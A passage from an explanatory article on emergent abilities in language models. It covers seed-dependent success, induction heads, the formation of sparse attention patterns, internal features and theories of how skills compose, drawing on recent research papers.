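| Llama 2 13B, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |
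| Llama 2 13B, Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |

The two versions of the 13-billion-parameter model predicted Basque text equally well, but their scores on the Basque tests differed by seven points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when the training text included English. Without English there was no such rise, although the perplexity curves looked much the same. Elhady and colleagues point out that this contradicts a general rule that abilities emerge once the loss is low enough.

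The pattern test in the last column explains much of the difference. The model sees a few lists with one item picked out of each, such as the largest number, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new list. The prompt contains no instructions, so the test measures in-context learning with very little language. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on Basque alone reduced this score almost to zero within the first few steps, and the score only partly recovered. The model kept learning Basque, but it had lost much of its ability to use the examples in a prompt, which the Basque tests also require.

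English text therefore seems to have preserved an existing ability that the model needed to show what it had learned about Basque. Including English in only the first tenth of training worked about as well as including it throughout. The researchers also tried training without any English while repeatedly averaging the model's weights with earlier ones to keep them from changing too fast. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this gave a perplexity of 2.71 and an accuracy of 41.4%, compared with 2.79 and 35.2% for ordinary training on the same Basque text. Differences in training text therefore don't fully explain the gap.

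The size of the effect depended on how well the model predicted Basque text beforehand. For Llama 3.1, which predicted it well, leaving out English lowered its score by less than one point. Elhady's result also does not contradict the finding of Du's group in the setting they studied, which was pretraining from scratch on a constant mixture of text. It does show that the loss measured on one kind of text can fail to reveal that a model has lost an ability which that text rarely requires.

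### The same training can succeed or fail

To see how much depends on the seed, researchers have to train many models of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), researchers trained small transformers, using 250 seeds per size on a counting task and 200 on addition. They varied either the number of layers or the width, meaning the number of attention heads in each layer.

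In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60 in the test. In the addition task, it trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers made addition easier by labelling the digit positions and having the model write the answer from the last digit to the first, as people do on paper. These tests measure whether a model has learned a procedure that also works on longer problems.

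At many sizes, the runs on both tasks fell into two clusters, successes and failures, as already described for addition. A scaling curve built from one run per size can therefore look smooth or sudden, depending on which cluster each run happens to land in. In the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumped while the curve for seed 205 rose almost in a straight line, although both used the same data and settings.

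A gradual change in the odds of success can produce a jump. Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed runs 10% at every model size, and only the chance of success, q, changes with size. The average score is then q × 95 + (1 − q) × 10.

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 44% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 61% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 87% | 95% |

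The average score rises by 17 to 26 points with each increase in model size. The most common score is the same for the first two sizes, then rises by 85 points when the chance of success passes one half. A laboratory that trains one model of each size would see a single jump from 10% to 95% about 68% of the time, but not always at the same size. In another 28% of cases, at least one larger model would do worse than a smaller one.

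The results of the addition experiments were much the same. The most common score rose sharply at a certain size, while the average score, the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score of those runs rose more gradually. The main exception was a sudden improvement between two and three layers.

That exception suggests that size does matter. In the counting task, single-layer models failed on the longer sequences at every width and with every seed, although they were almost perfect on sequences as long as those in training. The researchers define the minimum capacity as the smallest size at which any run succeeds. It can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably overestimate it.

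Chance can make larger models look worse. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept getting better as width increased, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded, which lowered the average.

### From counting to exam questions

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it using already trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They then continued training all the weights on a mixture of news articles and MMLU practice questions. In the main experiments, they repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights.

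With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models formed two clusters. Models in the first scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to answer with one of the four letters. Models in the second scored 25% or more because they had learned to give a valid answer, and some had also recovered part of the knowledge needed to choose the right one. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around or above 25% with the same mixture. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models went through the training data five times and the smaller ones twice. The share of MMLU questions in the mixture also mattered.

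To check that the scoring had not created this gap, the researchers looked at the loss on the answers and applied Hartigan's dip test. The test plots the share of runs at or below each possible score, finds the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce, and measures the largest difference between the two curves. For the 0.5-billion-parameter models with 10% MMLU questions, a single-peaked distribution would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times.

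Continuous scores even revealed clusters of runs that accuracy had hidden. Two failing models both score 0% on accuracy, but one may give the right letter a probability of 5% and the other a probability of one in a million, and only the loss shows the difference. Continuous scoring cannot merge two groups of runs whose models assign very different probabilities.

The language-modelling losses of the same 80 models were distributed around a single smooth peak, so the split on MMLU did not appear in how well the models predicted text in general.

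The same work also trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the incorrect one produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Of 80 six-layer models, most applied the correct rule every time, but some never did. Three-layer models formed a single group, with rates of correct use spread widely around 70%. The larger models were more consistent, but the random seed still influenced which rule they learned.

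### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a hundred models of the same size were trained on the same text, with only the random seed changed. If size alone decided whether a model has an ability, either all of them would have it or none would. If loss decided, models with the same loss would perform alike. If chance mattered beyond its effect on loss, some models would be able to do the task while others with the same loss would not, and the share that could do it would grow with model size.

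In the experiments with small transformers, models of the same size had very different results, so size can't be the only cause, at least for the tasks tested. There may still be a minimum size below which no run succeeds. For larger models, the Qwen experiment favours chance over loss, because the MMLU loss split but the general loss did not. However, those two distributions don't show whether the successful models also had slightly lower general losses than the failed ones.

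Replacing part of a trained model is also a limited substitute for pretraining it again. The experiment shows that random starting weights in the last layers can determine whether a model relearns how to answer exam questions when it sees few of them, but the lower layers kept most of what Qwen had learned from a huge body of text. The researchers chose a training mixture too small to restore the original MMLU score, and it contained practice questions for that test. We therefore can't use the share of failures in this experiment to estimate how often a full pretraining run would fail. Full pretraining might fail less often because it lasts far longer and offers many more chances to learn, or more often for some abilities because every layer would start from random weights.

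Fully pretrained models give some direct evidence. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some of the smallest Pythia models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten runs at 160 million parameters did. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three ordinary 3-billion-parameter models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training text. Their average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

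Such close averages suggest that the seed has little effect on overall performance at that size. They are weaker evidence about any single ability, because a large difference on one task can disappear in an average over many. Three runs are also too few to detect occasional failures. If one run in ten failed to acquire an ability, three runs would still all succeed 73% of the time. The same applies to the three long runs by Du's group, which were their only evidence for a common threshold on MMLU. To decide between loss and chance for a model of useful size, researchers would need dozens of complete pretraining runs, and would have to record the loss and the score on each task for every run.

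## What changes inside a model when an ability appears?

Researchers look for what changes inside a model by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after it acquires an ability. For several simple tasks, they have found the change in the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The best-understood example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text.

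### How an induction head continues a pattern

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. An attention head updates a token's list with information from the tokens before it. It computes a score for each available token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / Σ e^(score of i), summed over all available tokens i

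The head then adds a weighted average of those tokens' information to the current token. The weights for a whole text make up the head's attention pattern. Early in training the weights are nearly equal, so each of 500 tokens gets about 0.2% of the weight. A sparse pattern puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens.

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and "Mrs" and "Dursley" are each a single token. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Dursley" as the next token. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the record at "Dursley" shows that it followed "Mrs". An induction head in the later layer compares the current "Mrs" with these records, gives most of its attention to "Dursley" and copies it, which makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. In general, the pair of heads predicts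 B after A B … A.

A single layer isn't enough, because a head computes each score only from the two tokens involved. Without the record from an earlier layer, the entry for "Dursley" doesn't show which word came before it.

The procedure works for any A and B. Researchers therefore detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that memorising common word pairs doesn't help. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

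### A jump early in pretraining

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. The difference stayed below 0.15 until the models had been trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and hardly changed after that. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

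Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss, whereas learning arithmetic, for instance, would not. The gain was about the same for models of many sizes, but one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed it.

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the gain. In one, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each token's score could also depend on the token before it, which allowed one layer to do what normally takes two. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In the other, they removed individual heads from trained models and found that in small models built only from attention layers, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

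"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not report removing induction heads from its largest models, so the evidence for those models is mostly that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. It does describe induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that went beyond literal copying. One helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the matching word in the other language. Another matched lines of made-up text by their type, putting about 65% of its attention on the right earlier lines.

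This measure of in-context learning also covers more than solving a task from worked examples. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that Yin and Steinhardt later attributed few-shot learning to a different set of attention heads, called function vector heads. We therefore can't assume that the formation of induction heads explains how GPT-3 learned to add from examples in its prompt.

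Aoyama and colleagues also found that the timing is predictable. If a model updates its weights after every B passages of C tokens each, induction heads form after about

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, that gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 passages and about 410 million for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, roughly 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not improve the prediction. Three seeds gave nearly the same result.

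### Other abilities appear at random moments

Most abilities may be less punctual. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size came in ten versions with different seeds, and each version had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. The models had to predict one token in each of four tasks:

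| Task | What the model sees | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string of numbers, then the same string without its last number | The missing number |
| In-context repetition | A text that contains "attention", then "atten" | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | A sentence in which John gives something to Mary, cut off before her name | "Mary" |

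They defined the point of emergence as the first training step t at which the correct token y* is the model's most probable continuation of the prompt x:

argmax p_t(y | x) = y*

To find the checkpoint where the ability first appears, the researchers repeatedly halved the range of checkpoints that could contain it. This method works only if a model keeps an ability after gaining it, which they checked.

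The point in training at which models learned the copying task varied widely between seeds, and some of the smallest models never learned it. Identifying the indirect object was harder, and models with around 124 million parameters still failed on most seeds. In-context repetition, which an induction head can perform, appeared early even in small models, consistent with the regular timing that Aoyama's group found.

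The Pythia results also bear on whether the point at which an ability appears depends on loss or chance. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same experiments, reports that models of the same size reached similar training losses but differed greatly in ability. It doesn't give the loss for each seed, so small differences in loss could still have mattered.

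Checking whether the correct token ranks first is an all-or-nothing test, so the researchers also plotted the token's probability. In one 410-million-parameter model, this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. A scoring threshold can't produce that jump, but there may have been earlier progress at very low probabilities, which only the log-probability would show. The jump also may not have been instantaneous. A gap of 1,000 steps covers about 2 billion tokens, nearly as many as the window in which Olsson's models acquired in-context learning.

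### Putting later attention patterns into an earlier model

To find out what had changed during the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the earlier model on the same prompt, but replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one. Everything else, including the information that the head collected from each token, still came from the earlier checkpoint.

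A head's output is the product S × V, where S contains the attention weights and V the information available from each token. The test replaces S with S′, the later model's attention weights, so the output becomes S′ × V. If the probability of the correct answer rises, the earlier model lacked the right attention pattern but could already use the information once the head collected it.

The researchers ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised that probability, then replaced the patterns of the top 16 together. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In the copying example, replacing only two patterns closed most of it. Before the jump, those two heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, much like the pair that makes up an induction head. In the sentence about John and Mary,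 a head that had put much of its weight on "John" shifted most of it to "Mary".

Replacing the earlier model's attention patterns with the later model's gives stronger evidence than seeing two changes happen at the same time, because the replacement itself produces the ability. But most of a copying task is finding the right number, and the inserted pattern already points to it because the later model computed that pattern for the same prompt. The experiment doesn't give the earlier model a general way to find the right token in a new prompt.

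The researchers used single prompts because even prompts for the same task could become solvable at different times. To see whether the same heads were involved, they compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in seven of the 410-million-parameter models. On average, two prompts shared six heads, about 23% of the distinct heads in their combined sets, compared with 5% expected by chance. The overlap varied widely, from ten shared heads in one model to two in another, which was barely above chance. Different prompts may activate a common copying mechanism at different times, but the overlap alone doesn't establish this.

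The largest of these models is also less than 1/400 the size of GPT-3, and the tasks are far simpler than an exam or a maths word problem. Solving a word problem takes many correct steps, and the right attention pattern for one token might contribute very little to the solution.

### Why finding the right tokens takes so long

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for a task in natural text, so Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial task for which they did know it. The model receives a row of random 0s and 1s and must produce a second row. Each bit in the second row is the parity of a fixed selection of bits in the first, which is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the selected bits are 1, 0 and 1, the parity is 0.

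Parity gives no reward for a partly correct selection. If the answer depends on three random bits, knowing two of them still leaves an even chance of 0 or 1. The model has to find all three, and the number of possible selections grows quickly with the length of the row:

| Bits in the row | Bits that matter | Possible selections | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Learned |
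| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | Learned |
| 32 | 16 | 601 million | Not learned |

With a row of 16 bits, selections of about half the bits were the hardest, and very small and very large selections were easier, so sparsity alone doesn't make a pattern difficult. The total loss fell in steps, one each time the model learned the selection for an output bit. In one step, two attention heads went from attending almost evenly across the bits to attending to the correct ones. The order in which the model learned the output bits varied with the random seed.

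The researchers then artificially raised the attention scores of the correct bits. Models learned almost at once, and even the task with 8 relevant bits out of 16 took under 1,000 steps. Calculating parity was evidently easy compared with finding the relevant bits.

A second task tested the effect of longer contexts. The model saw rows of coloured cells and had to infer the rule that set each cell's colour from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Those three cells were always in the same relative position, but the period without progress grew as rows got longer. With 512 cells per row, models learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers again raised the attention scores for the relevant cells, the delay shrank to about 100 steps at every length. Longer rows also meant fewer examples in each batch, because the number of tokens per batch stayed fixed, but that alone can't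 explain the delay if better attention shortens it so much.

These tasks suggest that larger Pythia models learn sooner because they have more attention heads. When the total width of the network was fixed, many small heads usually worked better than a few large ones. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares heads to lottery tickets, since each is another chance to find the right pattern. This explanation is still a hypothesis for language models, because the Pythia sizes differ in more than their number of heads. They also differ in their number of layers, and adding layers made the parity task harder. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it.

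### A plateau and then a feedback loop

Learning where to attend can be slow at first and then fast, even in tasks without parity's all-or-nothing structure. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a simplified model. The model receives T random tokens, of which only the last matters, and must learn to attend to that token and to transform it into the right answer.

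At the start, the relevant token gets only 1/T of the attention, so the model learns very slowly how to transform it. Until the model has learned something about the transformation, extra attention to the token hardly improves the answer, so training barely increases it. As the transformation improves, attending to the token helps more, and training increases the attention. This speeds up learning of the transformation, which strengthens attention further.

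The way scores become weights makes the change more abrupt. If the relevant token's score exceeds the others by Δ, its share of the attention is

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1) × e^(−Δ))

If the relevant token is one of 512 and its attention score is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 higher than the others', it gets 0.2%, 1.4%, 10%, 44% or 85% of the attention, respectively. Even if its score rose steadily, its share of the attention would stay low for a long time and then increase quickly.

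In this simplified model, the length of the plateau was roughly proportional to

T × √d / B

where d is the number of values that represent each token and B is how many times the relevant token occurs in the text. Doubling the length of the text doubles the wait, and showing the relevant token four times cuts it to a quarter. Ordinary small transformers also had a plateau followed by a sharp improvement, though the exact relationship depended on the architecture and the optimizer.

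Zucchet and colleagues then studied a task that an induction head can solve. The model sees a list of pairs, such as K 3 and Z 7, followed by one of the letters, and must give the number paired with it. Doubling the number of pairs made the ability take almost five times as long to appear. They suspect that the delay grows so steeply because two layers must learn sparse patterns together, and the two patterns did form at the same time.

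Repetition in the training data made the ability appear sooner, even when the test contained no repetition. Repeating the relevant pair within a text made it appear up to four times sooner, because more of the model's initial, evenly spread attention fell on useful tokens. Using some letters more often across the whole training set made it appear up to twice as soon. The model learns the frequent cases first, which draws its attention to the right position and helps with the rare ones. Too much repetition, however, led models to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner, that failed on ordinary lists.

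A model may have to go through several such plateaus. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers on sequences where several groups of earlier positions affected the next token to different degrees. The models learned in stages, and at each stage they learned a new sparse attention pattern for the next most important group.

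This theory describes changes over time within a training run. But most reported jumps in large models, as Zucchet's group points out, are plotted against total computation, which combines model size with length of training. Other parts of a network can also learn abruptly, so the theory doesn't show that sparse attention causes every sudden gain.

### When internal features form

Attention heads determine where information comes from, but a model also needs ways to represent it. Ge, Shu and colleagues traced how these representations develop (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, 2025). They used a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the text, such as plural nouns. They fitted a single crosscoder to 32 checkpoints at once, which let them follow the strength of the same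 feature throughout training.

In Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, most features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Before that, the loss had fallen a long way because the models had learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Some features then appeared abruptly and others gradually.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That order makes sense because an induction head depends on a previous-token head. The timing is harder to reconcile with the earlier work, because step 10,000 is about 20 billion tokens into training, well after induction heads normally form. One possible reason is that Ge and colleagues looked for features in a middle layer that respond to particular repeated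 patterns, while a test for induction heads needs only one head anywhere in the model that can copy random tokens.

More complex features tended to form later, but the relationship was weak. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features. The correlation between its ratings and when the features formed was 0.31, so timing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

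Ge's group also linked features to a simple grammatical ability. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model must match the verb to "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", and the features that contributed most changed during training. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the ability, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it.

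### Is this emergence in the stricter sense?

Finding the responsible components doesn't settle whether an ability is emergent in the sense used for complex systems. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold. The evidence on induction heads and on the four Pythia tasks meets them to different degrees:

| Condition | Induction heads | Pythia tasks |
|---|---|---|
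| Scaling: more components bring a new organisation with a simpler description | Two layers make the mechanism possible; further size matters little | Larger models succeed more often, but a simpler description is missing |
| Criticality: a rapid change brings a new organisation | Heads form in a short window | Attention patterns change as the probability jumps |
| Compression: the model uses a compact representation | One copying rule covers any pair of tokens | Not shown |
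| Novel bases: the model develops a new internal "alphabet" | Not shown | Not shown |
| Generalization: the ability carries over to different tasks | Works on random tokens; some heads also help with translation | Some heads serve several prompts; other tasks not tested |

Emergence requires, at minimum, a simpler description of the network that predicts what it does without the details beneath, as the laws of fluids predict the flow of water without following each molecule. For a language model, Berti and colleagues ask whether a compact mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the mechanism makes the individual weights unnecessary for predicting the behaviour.

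Induction heads in small models come close to passing all three. They form together with the ability, removing them destroys most of it, and the rule "find the last A and copy what followed" predicts the output on random sequences. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an even clearer case. It reduces the training of a minimal transformer to 19 quantities and finds that three of them make up the induction head. When only those three were allowed to change, the head formed in much the same way, and slightly faster. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is still too indirect to answer the third question.

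The Pythia experiments answer the first two questions for single prompts. They don't yet answer the third, because a list of 16 heads chosen for their effect on one prompt doesn't predict what the model will do with the next. Krakauer's group considers a result from Angelica Chen and others more promising. In BERT, an older language model, the loss dropped suddenly as certain attention heads began to follow the grammatical structure of sentences. This may allow a simpler description of what the network does.

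Krakauer and colleagues argue that a sudden jump in performance isn't enough to call an ability emergent. They give the example of a computer program that works only when its last part is in place. Adding that part improves performance at once, but they wouldn't call the improvement emergent. An induction head could produce a similar jump, since a model with a previous-token head still can't continue A B … A with B until a later head uses the information the previous-token head has recorded.

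## How can gradually learned skills produce an abrupt gain?

Theories of composition start from the fact that a model can't do a task that needs several skills until it has all of them. The theory of discrete skills explains nearly the reverse: how a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many abrupt gains. Percolation theory, from physics, describes how scattered facts join into general knowledge once there are enough of them.

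### When a task needs several skills at once

Suppose that a task needs four skills, and that a model applies each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Then

success = p × p × p × p = p⁴

When each skill's reliability p rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the task's success rate rises about fivefold, from 13% to 66%.

The formula is the same as the one for all-or-nothing scoring, except that the exponent is the number of skills rather than the number of tokens in the answer. Producing a single token can require several skills. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, a model has to combine two facts, that Tokyo is the capital of Japan and that Japan uses the yen. The answer is one word, so partial credit for correct tokens can't reveal that a model has learned only one of the facts. A researcher would have to test them separately.

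Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tried this with small image generators, where the skills are easy to separate. The training pictures showed large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small circles. The hardest test was to draw a small blue triangle, which differs from every training picture in at least two features. Classifiers estimated the probabilities that each generated image had the right shape, colour and size, and the researchers multiplied the three to get a score. The models first learned to draw combinations that were one change away from a training picture. They learned to draw the small blue triangle later and rather suddenly, after about 40 passes through the data. Adding the three probabilities instead gave a score that rose smoothly.

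This result supports the product rule less than it appears to, because the researchers built the multiplication into the score. Colour was also the last feature that the models mastered. Once shape and size are nearly perfect, the product nearly equals the accuracy on colour alone, so multiplying makes the rise only slightly sharper. The experiment does show that a model can produce a combination it has never seen, and that the slowest skill determines when it can do so.

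Okawa and colleagues also worked out how long a model should need if it either has a skill or lacks it. With a chance q of acquiring each skill at any training step, the probability of having all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − q)^t)ⁿ

For q = 1%, the formula gives these times:

| Skills needed | 10% chance of having them all | 90% chance of having them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 11 | Step 230 |
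| 4 | Step 83 | Step 364 |
| 16 | Step 200 | Step 501 |

A task that needs 16 skills instead of one takes only about twice as long to reach a 90% chance of success. The rise from 10% to 90% is slower with 16 skills, taking 301 steps instead of 219. It looks more abrupt because it follows a long flat stretch, and because scaling plots usually have a logarithmic axis, on which the 16-skill rise from step 200 to 501 is much narrower than the one-skill rise from step 11 to 230.

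According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models trained on algorithmic tasks gradually learned internal features while their performance stayed poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task.

### Skills that fail together and skills that clash

Real skills are rarely independent. If a task needs four skills, each with reliability p, its success rate can range from 4p − 3 (or zero, if that is negative) to p. The rate is near p when all four skills fail on the same questions, as may happen when a question is long and confusing. It is near the lower limit when they fail on different questions, because nearly every failure then makes another answer wrong.

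| Reliability of each skill | Failures on the same questions | Independent failures | Failures on different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 66% | 60% |

The same gradual improvement in the component skills can therefore produce a gradual curve or a steep one. Predicting the curve requires knowing how often each skill fails and on which questions.

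All three columns assume that a model which has the skills can also combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. The researchers taught four language models operations on strings of digits without changing the models themselves. They used soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed in the input. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. When the models applied two such operations in one step, average accuracy was between 1% and 6%. When they wrote out the result of the first operation before applying the second, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

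For all 27 pairs of operations, every model's accuracy at doing both in one go was significantly below the product of its accuracies on each separately. The way the failures happened to overlap can't explain this, because two skills that each succeed 90% of the time must both succeed at least 80% of the time. The skills were therefore interfering with each other. Operations combined much better with those that had appeared beside them in training, with a median accuracy of 100%.

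Soft prompts are an unusual way to acquire a skill, and the result may not carry over to pretraining. But ordinary further training can have the same problem. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) split a chess task into converting a position from compact notation to a drawn board, reasoning on the board, and converting it back. Qwen3-8B learned the separate steps but got almost none of the full problems exactly right, while a model trained on the full sequence got 91% right.

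The product rule therefore needs another factor:

success = c × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where c is the probability that the model combines the skills correctly. If c stays near zero, the task fails however good the parts become. If a model learns to combine skills late in training, the jump comes from c, and measuring the parts would give no warning of it.

### More combinations as the loss falls

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about combinations of skills. They model language as a network linking skills to the short texts that require them. Each text requires k skills, drawn at random. For example, to understand a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", a reader must work out who "they" refers to, follow a cause and know something about demonstrations.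 A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill on which it answers comprehension questions correctly, and its competence on a pair of skills is the same share for texts that require both.

The theory connects competence to loss through a scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No model can remove the 1.61, and the rest is the excess loss. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's misunderstandings rise and fall with the excess loss. Increasing both N and D tenfold roughly halves it. A fall in total loss of about 10%, from 2.01 to 1.81, halves the excess loss from 0.40 to 0.20.

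Their main result is that if the excess loss falls by a factor of m, the theory guarantees at least as much competence on combinations of m skills as it previously guaranteed on single skills. The argument joins texts into groups of m. A group has m times as many chances for a mistake, but the model now makes mistakes 1/m as often, so the share of groups with a mistake matches the earlier share of single texts with one. Each group also requires m × k random skills, which can be treated as k combinations of m skills each. The mistakes could still be concentrated in particular combinations. Random graph theory limits this, because when skills are assigned at random, the small set of texts that the model gets wrong can't contain most of the texts for nearly every skill.

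If a model is good at single skills, scaling both parameters and text tenfold should make it equally good at pairs of skills, and a second tenfold increase should make it equally good at groups of four. Three tenfold increases take the training text from 10 billion tokens to 10 trillion, and the model from single skills to groups of eight. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² such groups, far more than 10 trillion tokens could contain, so most of the combinations the model handles would be new to it.

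This doesn't contradict the product rule, in which p is the reliability of a skill on its own. Arora and Goyal measure each skill in texts that also require others, and count any mistake in a text against every skill it requires, so their single-skill scores already include some of the errors that come from combining skills. Their theory also doesn't predict a jump. They describe emergence as "slow", with competence on combinations lagging modestly behind competence on single skills. The theory assumes that skills mix at random in ordinary text, so it doesn't guarantee competence on deliberately odd combinations like those in the digit experiments.

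### Do the parts come first in pretraining?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested composition in models pretrained on ordinary text. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and chained them into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

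Models trained on different collections of text learned the skills in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation, then the harder and composite tasks. The agreement was much weaker when the threshold for counting a skill as learned was a fraction of each model's own best score.

In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. If a task requires a skill, a model can't succeed at the task more often than at the skill, so these 22 cases shouldn't occur. The three most extreme cases all involved finding the first letter of a word. The most likely explanations are noise and a mismatch between the separate test of a skill and what the composite task requires.

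Liu's group also tried to predict a composite task's whole learning curve from tasks that the model represented similarly internally. Predictions using both simple and composite tasks were off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. With simple tasks alone, the error grew for every model, by an average of 13.5 points. The ability to combine skills seems to develop separately from the skills themselves, which is consistent with the extra factor c. The order of arrival is a weaker test than the product rule, which predicts the composite's accuracy at every checkpoint from the accuracies of its parts.

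### Abrupt skills under a smooth loss curve

When a task combines several skills, the skills may improve gradually while performance on the task jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume instead that the skills themselves are all-or-nothing. On their account, predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and how often each one is needed to predict text follows a power law.

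These assumptions produce a smooth loss curve in a few lines. Number the skills from most to least common, and suppose that each token depends on exactly one. The share of tokens that depend on skill k is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ

where α sets how quickly skills become rarer and ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Let the loss on a token be b before the model learns the relevant skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

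L(n) = a + (b − a) × Σ p(k), summed over every k above n

For large n, an integral approximates the sum of k^−(α+1) and gives n^−α / α, so

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (αζ) × n^−α

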